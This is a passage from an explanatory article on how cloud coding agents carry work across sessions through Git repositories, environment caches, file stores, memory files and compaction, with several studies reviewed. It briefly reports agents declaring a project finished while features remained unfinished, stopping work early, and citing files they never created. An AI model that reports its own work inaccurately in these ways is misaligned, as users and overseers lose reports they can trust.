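The outside store for source code is nearly always a Git repository, a folder whose history Git records as a series of saved versions called commits. The service clones the repository, copying it and its history into the container. The model makes its changes on a branch, a separate line of commits, and pushes the branch back to the shared copy, usually on GitHub. The branch then goes to the project's owners as a pull request, which is a request to merge it.

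Vibe Code Web, a coding agent from the French AI company Mistral, relies almost entirely on the GitHub repository to preserve work between sessions. According to Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle*, a session in 2026 could last at most 24 hours, or three hours while waiting for the user's reply. Mistral deletes the sandbox when the session ends, whatever the reason. Branches, commits and pull requests stay on GitHub, but compiled programs and other build products are lost unless the agent committed them. The user can read the old session's history but cannot resume it, so further work starts in a new session with a new clone.

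When a user starts a Claude Code cloud session from a terminal, the new machine clones the current branch from GitHub, so any work that hasn't been committed and pushed is missing. For a repository that isn't connected to GitHub, Claude Code uploads a bundle instead. The bundle includes the full history and uncommitted changes to tracked files, but not untracked files. If it exceeds 100 MB, Claude Code tries the current branch alone, and then a single snapshot without history.

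The bundle brings the code into the container, but Claude can't push its changes back to the shared copy unless the user has also set up GitHub access.

### A Codex task from checkout to diff

According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex starts a cloud task by creating a container and checking out the branch or commit the user selected. It then runs the setup script, which contains shell commands the user wrote to install what the project needs. If the project uses a common package manager such as pip or npm, Codex can install the dependencies without a script.

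The setup script has internet access and can use the user's secrets, such as a password for a private package server. Codex removes these secrets before the agent starts. The agent has no internet access unless the user allows it, so the script normally has to install every package the agent will need.

The script and the agent run in separate shell sessions. If the script sets an environment variable with `export`, the variable disappears when the script's shell closes. OpenAI recommends adding the variable to `~/.bashrc`, which new shells read when they start.

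During the agent phase, the model runs commands in a loop, edits files and tests its changes. At the end, Codex displays an answer and a diff, a line-by-line list of what changed. The user can turn the diff into a pull request or ask a follow-up question. The diff may be only two lines long, even if the agent needed gigabytes of installed software to write and test it.

Installing that software for every task would be slow, so in 2026 Codex caches the container's state for up to 12 hours. It builds the cache by checking out the repository's default branch, running the setup script and saving the result. This happens before the agent starts, so the cache contains none of the agent's edits. When the cache expires, users lose no work, but the next task has to wait for the setup script to run again.

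That wait can be long. In *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), OpenAI credited cached containers with cutting the median completion time of new tasks and follow-ups by 90%. OpenAI didn't give the times in minutes, but if caching alone achieved this, most of a typical task's time must previously have gone to preparation.

One user in the OpenAI forum thread *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache* did not see the improvement. Their project, written in the programming language Elixir, often took 13 minutes or longer to set up, including five to ten minutes to build a table for a code-checking tool. After OpenAI introduced caching, a change of a few lines still took 15 minutes, and the user couldn't find out what the cache included. The cause is unclear, but someone who started only one task a day would see much the same even with a working cache, because it would expire between tasks.

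Codex also discards the cache if the user changes the setup script, environment variables or secrets. On business and enterprise plans, everyone with access to an environment shares its cache, so one person's edit to the setup script can make the whole team wait.

### What the maintenance script repairs

A cached container can be several hours older than the code that Codex puts into it. Suppose Codex builds the cache at 9:00, when the project doesn't use a Python library called `holidays`. At 14:00 a user starts a task on a branch where a colleague has just added it. Codex resumes the cached container and checks out the branch, which adds the new code but not the library. The tests fail as soon as Python tries to import it.

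The optional maintenance script is for this situation. Codex runs it when resuming a cached container, after checking out the task's branch and before the agent starts. Here the script could repeat the usual install command. The package manager would compare the branch's list of dependencies with what is already on the disk and download only `holidays`, which should take seconds.

The script does only what the user wrote in it, and some code changes are too large for it to handle. If the saved state no longer works with the code, the user can press "Reset cache" to have Codex build a new one.

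### A Claude Code session and its snapshot

Anthropic keeps its cached environments longer. Each Claude Code cloud session gets a fresh virtual machine with a new clone of the repository. The machine comes with common programming languages, build tools and databases. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists approximate limits of 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk space.

The first session in an environment runs the user's setup script before Claude Code starts. Anthropic then takes a snapshot of the file system, and later sessions start from that snapshot instead of running the script. As of 2026, the snapshot expires after roughly seven days, and Anthropic rebuilds it sooner if the user changes the script or the list of websites the machine may contact. The cache builds only if the script finishes within about five minutes. The 13-minute Elixir setup would exceed that limit, so its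 owner would have to run some steps in parallel or move the slowest one into the background.

The snapshot saves only the disk, so installed packages survive but running programs don't. PostgreSQL, a database program that Anthropic installs on every machine, stores its tables in files and runs its server in memory. If the setup script starts the server and fills some tables, the table files should be in the snapshot, but Claude has to run `service postgresql start` in a new session before it can query them. Docker, which runs software in its own containers, also keeps its downloaded images, but Claude has to start the containers again in each session.

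Claude can also install packages during a session. They go onto the same disk, but Anthropic took the snapshot earlier, so other sessions don't get them. To keep such a package, the user has to add it to the setup script.

A snapshot nearly a week old is likely to lag behind the code. Claude Code handles this with a SessionStart hook, a command that runs whenever a session starts or resumes. The user can store the hook in the repository and have it run `npm install`, for example. The hook serves the same purpose as Codex's maintenance script, but it runs every time, which delays each start.

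### Starting a session and resuming one

A resumed Claude Code session keeps its old conversation but may run on a different machine. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, a cloud session stops after a period without activity, and Anthropic reclaims its virtual machine. If the user reopens the session, Anthropic provides a fresh machine and restores the conversation. Shell commands that were still running are lost, as are subagents, the extra model instances that Claude starts to handle parts of a task. Resuming a session runs its hooks but doesn't rerun the setup script.

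Anthropic doesn't specify there whether Claude's uncommitted edits also return. It is safer to assume they don't and to have Claude push its work before a long break. Otherwise the restored conversation could describe changes that are no longer in the files, as with the missing `sales` variable in the earlier example.

Users can also move a session to their own computer with the `--teleport` command. It gets the conversation from Anthropic and the code from GitHub, so it works only if Claude has already pushed the session's branch. After the move, the two copies are separate, and new work on the laptop doesn't appear in the cloud.

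When the task is complete, the user can create a pull request from the web interface. In its help centre, Anthropic describes Claude creating one automatically. Either way, the changes are then on GitHub and no longer depend on the machine.

### Copilot and Jules

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly called the Copilot coding agent, works in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes customising that environment with setup steps stored in the repository, in a file named `copilot-setup-steps.yml`. These steps run before Copilot starts each task.

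Developers can review a change to this file like any other code change, and it takes effect once the file is on the default branch. The sample file in GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* caches the packages that npm downloads. A new Copilot environment can take the packages from the cache, but it still has to run the install command, so this saves less time than starting from a complete disk image.

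If a setup step fails, Copilot skips the remaining steps and begins work with whatever is already there. The model may then have to install the missing software by trial and error, which GitHub warns can be slow and unreliable. For private packages, it may be impossible. Claude Code, by contrast, won't start a session if the setup script fails.

Google's Jules is closer to Claude Code. According to Google's *Environment setup*, each task runs in a short-lived virtual machine. Jules works out from the repository what to install for a simple project, but for a complicated one the user writes a setup script and clicks "Run and Snapshot". Jules then starts later tasks in the same repository from the saved image. Google announced snapshots on 5 August 2025 in *Environment snapshots for faster tasks* and gives no expiry time for them.

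Jules avoids the missing-database problem by not supporting long-running processes in setup scripts. Google's *FAQ* tells users to use only commands that finish, such as installs and tests.

### Uploaded files have their own lifetime

Some inputs, such as a customer's sales records, may be too large or too private to commit to a repository. Developers who use a model through an API can upload such files to the provider's file store, which has its own rules about deletion.

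OpenAI keeps most uploads to its Files API until someone deletes them. Files for batch jobs, which process many requests together, expire after 30 days by default. A developer can also set a file to expire between one hour and 30 days after its creation.

To use a stored file, the developer lists its ID when creating a container, and OpenAI copies the file in. It also copies in any files the developer includes in the model's input. One upload can therefore supply a long series of 20-minute containers, each with its own copy.

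Files that the model creates in a Responses API container don't go back to this store, and they are lost when the container expires. Their IDs begin with `cfile`, while the IDs of stored uploads begin with `file`. In the forum thread *Downloading a file generated by code_interpereter tool*, a user explained this difference to a developer. In *Questions about Reponses code interpreter file system*, a developer moving from the Assistants API was also puzzled to find two kinds of file, only one of which expired.

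The outputs can also be hard to find. One developer in that second thread said the model's replies often failed to cite files that were in the container. Another sometimes received a link to a file the model had never created. Both ended up using the API to list the container's files and working from that list, which is more reliable than the model's account.

The developer uploads a file to Anthropic's file store and adds its ID to a request in a `container_upload` block, which places the file in the container. Files from Claude's output directory go into the same store.

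The service doesn't show Claude which files it has captured, so Anthropic suggests asking Claude to copy a file to the output directory and list the directory's contents in the same command. If Claude has saved a report in the wrong place, the developer can reuse the container and ask Claude to copy it to the output directory.

Under the rules Anthropic published in 2025, developers could download files that the code execution tool had created but not files they had uploaded, so they still needed their own copies of their uploads. Each file in the store could be up to 500 MB, and each organisation could store 100 GB in total.

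Anthropic warns that any API key from the same division of a developer's account can use these files, which aren't tied to one conversation or end user. A later session can therefore use an earlier session's files without a new upload, but a developer with many customers has to track which file belongs to whom.

Files in this store normally stay until someone deletes them, but there may be exceptions. An August 2026 copy of *Files*, in Anthropic's API reference, includes a `file_expired` error, and another version of *Files* allows a file to belong to a particular session. A program that depends on a file for months should probably check that it is still there.

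People who use ChatGPT without the API can get a similar effect from its projects, which make uploaded files available to every chat in the project.

### Notes for later sessions

A new session can repeat an old mistake even when the right code, packages and data are in place, because the model no longer has the conversation in which it found the solution. Developers deal with this by keeping notes in files.

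The simplest kind is an instruction file in the repository, which arrives with every clone. Codex reads `AGENTS.md` for instructions on testing a project and checking its style. Jules has read the same file since June 2025, according to Google's *Jules Agent Update* (2025). Claude Code's equivalent is `CLAUDE.md`. The personal `CLAUDE.md` that many users keep on their own computers is not available in cloud sessions.

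A repository can also hold a plan for one task. Anthropic recommends planning a complex change with Claude on the user's computer, saving the plan as a file such as `docs/migration-plan.md`, and pushing it. The user then starts a cloud session and tells Claude to carry out the plan. If Claude marks off the finished steps and commits the file, it can use the file in the next session to check which steps are done.

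A memory directory is a folder of notes that the harness keeps outside the repository. The harness puts the folder into each new container, the model reads the notes and adds to them, and the harness saves the changes. Anthropic's memory stores are one example. The notes can include things that the project's owners wouldn't want in the repository's permanent history, such as a list of approaches that failed.

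GitHub released Copilot Memory, a more structured system, in public preview on 15 January 2026 (GitHub, 2026). Copilot records short facts about a repository as it works, such as how the project connects to its database or which two settings files have to match. Other Copilot features can use these facts, so one that Copilot records while fixing a bug can help it review someone else's code.

The facts Copilot stores as memories go out of date, and some were never true of the main code. For example, it might record a logging convention from a branch that the owners later reject. GitHub (2026) considered a separate service to clean up old and conflicting memories but decided it would be complex and expensive. Instead, each memory includes citations to the lines of code that support it. Copilot checks those lines in the current branch and uses the memory only if they still support it. This works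 because checking a fact about a large codebase is much easier than discovering one.

When GitHub launched the preview, it said that Copilot's memories expire after 28 days. GitHub's current documentation states that a memory is deleted after 28 days without use, and that the timer may restart whenever Copilot successfully checks the memory and uses it. A memory that Copilot keeps verifying and using can now last indefinitely.

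Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, which covers the same system in the company's code editor, advises against storing a task's temporary status in persistent memory. "The tests need PostgreSQL" is a suitable memory, but "I have fixed two of the five failing tests" belongs in the plan file because it would soon be out of date.

### One bug fix in three containers

Suppose an online shop's invoicing program sometimes miscalculates the tax on refunds. A developer has a customer's CSV file of 400 refunded orders and wants a model to find the fault. In this example, the repository and environment cache work like Claude Code's, and the file store works like the one in Anthropic's API, a combination a developer might build into a custom service.

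On Monday, the service starts the first container, clones the repository and runs the setup script, which takes four minutes. It saves a snapshot of the disk, then copies the CSV file from the upload store into the container. The model starts PostgreSQL, loads the orders and finds 37 incorrect invoices, all with a discount. It writes a test that reproduces the error, adds its findings to a notes file, and pushes both to a new branch. It also saves a list of the 37 invoices in the output directory. Then it installs a debugging package and begins to rewrite the tax calculation. The developer goes home, and the service deletes the container before the model has committed the new code.

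On Tuesday, the second container starts from the snapshot within seconds. A colleague has since added a library to the branch, and the hook installs it. The service copies in the CSV file again. PostgreSQL isn't running and its tables are empty, so the model starts it and reloads the orders, which takes a minute. The half-written calculation is gone, but the notes record that discounts cause the error, so the model rewrites the calculation without repeating Monday's investigation. The test passes, and the model pushes the fix and opens a pull request.

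Nine days later, a reviewer asks for a second test, covering refunds in foreign currencies. The snapshot has expired, so the third container has to run the setup script again, which takes four minutes. Everything else the model needs is on the branch or in the upload store.

| Item | How it reached the later containers |
|---|---|
| Test, notes and finished fix | Repository |
| Project's packages | Cache on Tuesday; setup script again nine days later |
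| Customer's CSV file | Upload store |
| List of 37 incorrect invoices | Upload store, from Monday's output directory |
| Running database and loaded orders | Lost; the model restarted and reloaded it |
| Debugging package | Lost, because the model installed it after the snapshot |
| Half-written tax calculation | Lost; the model wrote it again |
| Monday's conversation | Not passed on, apart from what the model put in the notes |

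The half-written calculation was the only substantial work the model lost, and committing and pushing it on Monday evening would have saved it. The notes probably saved more time than the cache did. Without them, the model would still have had the failing test on Tuesday, but it would not have known about the connection with discounts and might have had to go through the 400 orders again to find it.

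## Can a model continue long work from files alone?

The invoicing example assumed that a new session could read the notes and carry on. Developers have tried this on much larger projects, and researchers have run controlled tests in which a model loses its variables, its conversation or its whole workspace. These losses can affect whether the task succeeds, how much time and money it takes, and how often the model misjudges what still exists. As in the sales example, a loss can slow a task without making it fail.

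### Anthropic's harness for long projects

Anthropic's engineering post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (26 November 2025) describes an attempt to use files to carry a project from one session to the next. A large project doesn't fit into one context window, so the agent has to build it over several sessions, each of which starts without the previous conversation.

Anthropic first ran Claude Opus 4.5 without any special files. It gave the model a short request, such as building a clone of claude.ai (its chat website), and ran it in a loop across many context windows with compaction turned on. The model did not produce a web app of professional quality. It often tried to build too much at once and ran out of context with a feature half written. In the next session, the model had the code but no explanation of it, so it had to guess what had happened and spent a long time getting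 the app to work again. Later in a project, the model sometimes saw existing features at the start of a new session and declared the whole job done.

The files had survived in both cases, but the new session lacked information about them, such as which parts were unfinished and how much of the project remained to be done.

Anthropic's solution was to put that information into files too. The first session gets its own prompt, which tells the model to prepare the project for later sessions. The model writes a startup script called `init.sh` and a log called `claude-progress.txt`, and makes the first Git commit. It also expands the user's request into a list of features. For the claude.ai clone there were more than 200, each with test steps and a field called `passes` that started as `false`. To test the "New Chat" button, for example, the model had to click it and check that a new conversation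 appeared in the sidebar.

The list is in JSON, a structured text format, because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite it in that form, according to a talk published by the AI Engineer conference (2026).

In each later session, the model reads the log and the commit history, makes a limited amount of progress, and updates the log before the session ends. Anthropic asks the model to leave the code orderly, documented and free of major bugs, so that it can start the next session on a new feature without cleaning up first. The feature list also gives the model a clear reason not to declare the project finished while, for example, 140 features are still marked as failing.

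Anthropic reported what it saw in its own runs but did not publish completion rates with and without these files. It also changed several things at once. According to VentureBeat, the researchers gave the coding agent testing tools, which helped it find bugs that weren't obvious from the code. Some of the improvement may have come from better testing. The demonstration covered only web apps, and Anthropic left open whether several specialised agents would do better than one general agent.

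### What compaction can lose

Anthropic's first attempt relied on compaction to carry the work forward. The harness usually starts compaction when it detects that the conversation has nearly filled the context window. It prompts a model to summarise the older messages, including the goal, the main decisions and the remaining steps, and then replaces those messages with the summary. The model continues the same session with a shorter history. Compaction doesn't change the container, so files and running programs stay as they were.

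The model has to write the summary before it's clear which details will matter later. In Monday's session of the refund example, it might write that 37 invoices were wrong and that all had a discount, but leave out the invoice numbers. It could also omit the exact wording of an error message or the reason for rejecting an earlier approach. Anthropic found that compaction didn't always give the model clear instructions for what to do next.

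A saved list of the 37 invoices would still be complete after compaction, but the model would have to know that the list existed. A good summary should therefore at least name the important files. A post on the software engineering blog Irrational Exuberance describes a simple safeguard in which the harness compacts a conversation and then makes the old version available as a virtual file, so the agent can look up anything the summary left out. The author was satisfied with the system, although most of the workflows using it did not need a large context window.

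A larger context window would postpone compaction, but it wouldn't remove every reason to shorten the conversation. In its guidance on managing context, Anthropic warns that models recall information less accurately as the text in the window grows longer. It says all models show this effect, some more strongly than others.

### Starting again with a clean conversation

A harness can also discard the whole conversation and start a new session with a handoff file, which Anthropic calls a context reset. Anthropic used resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Anthropic called this "context anxiety" in a March 2026 post about building complete applications. Compaction did not solve the problem, because the same session continued. Resets solved it, but they used more tokens (the small units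 in which providers measure and bill text), slowed the run and made the harness more complicated.

Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped behaving this way, so Anthropic dropped the resets for the new harness and ran the agents in one continuous session, using compaction to shorten the history.

This seems to conflict with the November post, in which compaction was not enough for the same model, but the two harnesses differed in other ways. In the later one, a planning agent first turned the user's short request into a full specification, and a separate evaluator tested the running app and reported bugs. The plan and the tests may have helped Opus 4.5 more than a fresh conversation would have.

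Even in the continuous session, the agents still used files to communicate. Before each stage of work, the agent that wrote the code and the evaluator exchanged files until they agreed on what the finished stage should do.

Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the player's input. The full harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. Both systems could use files, so the comparison is mainly evidence about planning and testing.

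Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the Sonnet 4.5 resets as an example of a design assumption that can go out of date as models improve. A finding about whether a model needs a reset may apply only to that model.

### A C compiler built in fresh containers

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, replaced both the container and the conversation at the end of each session. Carlini wanted to find out what Claude Opus 4.6 could barely achieve, and had it write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) dates the post to 5 February 2026.

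Sixteen agents worked at the same time, each in its own container. Carlini kept their shared Git repository outside the containers and mounted it at `/upstream` in each one, which made it accessible from inside without depending on any one container. Each agent cloned the repository into its own `/workspace` folder, worked on that copy, and pushed its changes back to `/upstream`. When a session ended, a loop started another one in a fresh container, where the agent could no longer access anything it had left only in the old `/workspace`.

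The agents also divided the work through files. To claim a task, an agent added a text file such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt` to the repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. An agent that finished its task merged the others' changes, pushed its own, and removed the task file.

Each new session began with no knowledge of the project, and Carlini found that agents spent significant time orienting themselves. To reduce this time, Carlini told them to keep detailed READMEs and progress files and to update them often. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. The tests printed only a few lines and wrote the rest to log files, where agents could search for errors without filling their context windows.

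The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, and it cost just under $20,000. The model read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. Each session averaged about $10 and a million input tokens. If all 16 agents ran continuously, an average session lasted about 2.7 hours.

The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines of code. It could build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processors, along with large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It also passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried.

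The compiler had serious defects, however. It couldn't build every project, and its own assembler and linker, which handle the last steps in producing a program, were unfinished and had bugs. The programs it produced were less efficient than those that GCC, an established compiler, produces even with all its optimisations turned off. It also relied on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because the code Claude could generate took up more than 60 KB and Linux allows only 32 KB.

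Carlini attributed the remaining problems to the limits of the model. Better notes would probably not have made the 16-bit code fit. New features also often broke old ones, and better notes might have helped with that, since a session that doesn't know why a piece of code exists can easily damage it. Carlini used automatic tests to check each change for this problem. The project had no comparison run in which the agents kept their conversations and containers, so we can't tell from the project how much the fresh starts hindered the work.

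The agents' worst delay came when they began compiling the Linux kernel. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler, so different agents found different bugs.

Carlini called this setup "a very early research prototype". It used Claude Code, an ordinary product, but Carlini built the loop, the shared repository and the tests around it, and spent most of the effort on the tests and other feedback that let Claude work without supervision. A standard hosted container doesn't include these additions.

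### Resetting the interpreter

None of these projects had a control group. *Agents Learn Their Runtime* (May, Salgarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on a different kind of loss. The model kept its conversation, but in some conditions it lost its Python variables after every action.

The task was a puzzle in which the model had to pack a bag with the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The model couldn't see an item's weight, value or class until it inspected the item, and it had a limited number of inspections. Some classes were forbidden, which the model could discover only by trying to take an item. It therefore couldn't solve the puzzle with one long script and had to carry information from step to step.

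May and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to produce example solutions to 1,000 easy puzzles. In one set of examples, the interpreter kept its variables between steps, and in the other it did not. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on each set. Then they tested both copies with both kinds of interpreter, on 100 easy puzzles and 100 hard ones. These are the results for the hard puzzles, where the score is the value of the chosen items as a share of the best possible value:

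| Variables in training | Variables in the test | Average score | Best possible solution found | Tokens per puzzle | Puzzles with missing-variable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 75.4% | 7 of 100 | 18,612 | 0% |
| Kept | Reset | 68.2% | 14 of 100 | 67,925 | 80% |
| Reset | Kept | 72.5% | 6 of 100 | 54,665 | 0% |
| Reset | Reset | 67.7% | 11 of 100 | 67,898 | 0% |

Resetting the interpreter had no clear effect on success. With resets, average scores were lower, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the models found the best possible solution more often. On the easy puzzles, all four average scores were between 81% and 83%. With only 100 puzzles of each kind, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

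The effect on token use was much larger. The model trained and run with resets used 3.6 times as many tokens as the one that always kept its variables, because it had to keep writing its data out again. The effects of training for resets persisted when May and colleagues gave that model an interpreter that kept variables. It still imported its libraries at every step and never reused its earlier variables, so it used nearly three times as many tokens as the model trained for that interpreter.

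Misjudgements about what still existed came mostly from the model that had learned to rely on its variables, when its interpreter was reset. In that condition, it tried to use missing variables in about 80% of the puzzles, even though its prompt included examples of how to work with resets and the harness listed the available variables at each step. These errors often led to a series of failed repairs. May and colleagues classed 49 of its attempts on the hard puzzles with resets as unstable, compared with none for the model that trained and ran with resets. But 34 of the first model's attempts were also unstable when it kept its variables, so the resets don't explain all of the instability.

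The experiment suggests that recovery can be harder than it was with the missing `sales` variable, at least for a small model trained on one type of puzzle. Larger models may recover better. The resets were also far more frequent than container expiry, which would typically remove the variables once, after a break.

### Starting fresh after every task

Many agents built for benchmarks have no long-term memory, so they can't provide evidence about it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found five that treat each task as independent, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. It contrasts them with agents for interactive use, such as Google's Gemini CLI, in which the model can add notes to a file for later sessions.

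Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, designed a test for agents that can keep their earlier work. They gave five agents several series of related machine learning problems, such as forecasting readings from different electricity systems. Each series had three to five problems, and the agents normally had 30 minutes per problem. In one version, an agent kept its conversation and workspace throughout a series. In the other, it started every problem with a new conversation and an empty workspace. Qin, Deng and colleagues scored the solutions on data that the agents hadn't seen.

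They measured the quality of the final solution and how quickly the agent found good ones. To measure speed, they averaged the best score so far over the whole time allowed, counting it as zero until the first valid solution. Suppose two agents each score 80 with their first valid solution and never improve on it, but one takes two minutes to find it and the other takes ten. Over 30 minutes, the first agent averages 74.7 and the second 53.3.

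The table gives the average final score of each agent when it started fresh, and the number of points it gained or lost by keeping its earlier work:

| Agent | Final score, starting fresh | Change in final score | Change in time-averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |
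| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their earlier work, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with much better ones. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, the best scores of agents that kept their work were an average of 24 points higher. By the end, the average lead was 1.2 points.

Most of the advantage of keeping earlier work came from reaching a first solution faster or starting with a better one. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner when it kept its earlier work. At a score of about 73, that time difference would by itself add about 22 points to the time-averaged measure, roughly the model's whole gain. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of the first solution, no agent still had an advantage from keeping its work.

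In one of the series, GPT-5.6-Sol also had 15, 30 or 60 minutes per problem. The more time it had, the less keeping earlier work improved its final and time-averaged scores. This suggests that a fresh start matters less when the agent has longer to catch up. But these resets came between problems. An agent that lost its workspace nine hours into a ten-hour task would have much more to recover and less time to do it.

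The results have other limits. Qin and colleagues repeated the full comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol but only once for each of the other agents. The main comparison also doesn't show whether the files or the conversation helped, because the agents either kept both or lost both.

### Notes from earlier tasks

To test the effect of notes alone, Qin and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every problem started with a new session. Agents could inherit only "insight cards" that agents had written after earlier experiments. Each card contained a claim, the evidence for it, the agent's confidence in it, and the conditions under which it might fail. Some runs received cards from the same series of problems, some from an unrelated series, and some received none.

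Relevant cards changed how the agents began, but they did not reliably improve the results. Compared with unrelated cards, they improved the first solutions of Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but lowered all three agents' time-averaged scores. Sonnet 4.6's first solution was 2.9 points worse, but its time-averaged score was 25.6 points higher. Final scores differed little for three agents and were lower for GPT-5.6-Sol.

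Compared with having no cards, unrelated cards improved the final scores of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 about as much as relevant ones did. The cards may have contained general advice useful for any forecasting or modelling problem. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, because the experiment used only one short series of problems.

The weak results for these cards are not strong evidence against progress files like Anthropic's, which have a different purpose. The cards passed on lessons from one problem to another, and an agent could work without those lessons. A progress file describes the state of a single unfinished project, and a new session that lacks it has to work out that state from the code.

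Notes can also cause misjudgements. In one run, very specific cards led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model. In others, agents applied an earlier lesson too broadly. These mistakes can be harder to notice than a missing variable, because an outdated note produces no error and the model may follow it for the rest of the task. Qin and colleagues suggest recording each note's source and when it applies, and revising notes that new evidence contradicts.

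## Did expiry ever limit how long a model could work?

Losing a workspace usually slows a model down. Expiry limits what the model can do only if the same model, with the same budget and harness but a longer-lived workspace, would finish tasks that it otherwise fails.

Two jobs in a container that lasts exactly one hour show the difference. In the first, a model cleans 50 spreadsheets and copies each one to outside storage as it goes. The container expires after the thirtieth, and the model continues with the thirty-first in a new container. In the second, the model runs a 90-minute simulation that keeps all its results in memory until the end. That job fails in every one-hour container but would finish in a two-hour one.

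Even in the second job, the model could rewrite the simulation to save its progress every ten minutes. So whether a workspace's lifetime limits how long a model can work depends partly on how well the model and its harness can get around it.

### Container lifetimes and time horizons

Comparing container lifetimes with the length of task that models could complete is one way to estimate whether the models needed longer than their containers lasted. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, tracks that length for leading models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human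 time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

In METR's January table (METR, 2026), GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4 had one of 101 minutes. The table below lists these and later estimates alongside the containers of the time, with confidence intervals in brackets. The Opus 4.6 estimate comes from METR's data as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* in October 2026.

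| Model and release | 50% time horizon, in human time | Container limit at the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | ChatGPT: unpublished, with users' guesses from 15 minutes to an hour |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 101 minutes (58–170) | Anthropic: 1 hour after creation |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes (117–480) | OpenAI: 20 minutes without use |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 minutes (170–729) | Anthropic: 30 days after creation |
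| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | Anthropic: 30 days after creation |

The two time columns measure different things. A horizon of 101 minutes means that Opus 4 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 101 minutes, not that the model worked for that long. METR does not publish exact running times, because they vary with the provider and the setup, but it says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents take fewer actions, look things up less, and often write a program in one go.

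Even if the shortest guess about the length of ChatGPT's sessions was right, a task at GPT-4's time horizon would have outlasted a session only if the model took more than four times as long as a person to do it.

Claude Opus 4 came closest to being limited by expiry. Anthropic released it in the same month as its code execution tool, whose containers expired after one hour even if they were still in use. A task at the model's time horizon would fit into that hour if the model worked at least 1.7 times as fast as a person. At three times human speed, the task would take 34 minutes.

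Some tasks would still have been too long. At three times human speed, an hour of running time corresponds to three hours of human work. Opus 4 would probably have failed most tasks of that length, but METR's curve falls gradually, so the model should have been able to complete some of them. A one-hour container could have expired before it finished. A fast model also can't shorten the running time of the programs it starts, such as a 50-minute training run for a small neural network.

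The one-hour rule lasted from May 2025 until some time that autumn. By November, a task at Opus 4.5's horizon would have taken a person less than six hours, and Anthropic's containers lasted 720 hours. Later estimates are less precise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quoted a METR researcher calling the measurement "extremely noisy", but even 66 hours is less than a tenth of the container's lifetime.

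When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The full title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

The comparison also depends on the success rate, because horizons are much shorter at 80%. According to Metavert, Opus 4.5's was about 49 minutes and Opus 4.6's about 70 minutes. On METR's older set of tasks, Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* described as about the same as older models. The work a developer could fairly safely give a model in mid-2025 would therefore have fitted into an hour even if the model worked no faster than a person.

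### Shorter limits still in use

Some services still have absolute limits shorter than Anthropic's. Fly.io, a competitor of these services, lists several in *Everyone says computers now*, a 2026 comparison. Vercel, a web hosting company, ends sessions after 24 hours on paid plans and 45 minutes on its Hobby plan. E2B has two limits on continuous running, 24 hours and one hour. AWS's agent sessions can last up to eight hours.

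A task at Opus 4.6's horizon would take a person 12 hours, so the model would have to work 16 times as fast to finish within Vercel's 45 minutes. These limits look more likely to cut work short than any of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But on Vercel and E2B the timer restarts when a developer pauses and resumes the workspace. According to Fly.io, an E2B pause takes about four seconds per gigabyte of memory, or roughly a minute for a 16 GB machine. On the one-hour plan, a developer's harness could keep a task going by pausing and resuming the workspace before each hour ran out, provided any program with an outside connection could reconnect.

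A long task could also easily reach the 15-minute default limit for AWS's Code Interpreter. Developers can fix this by raising the setting, but one who doesn't know about it may conclude that the model can't do the job.

### When the work pauses

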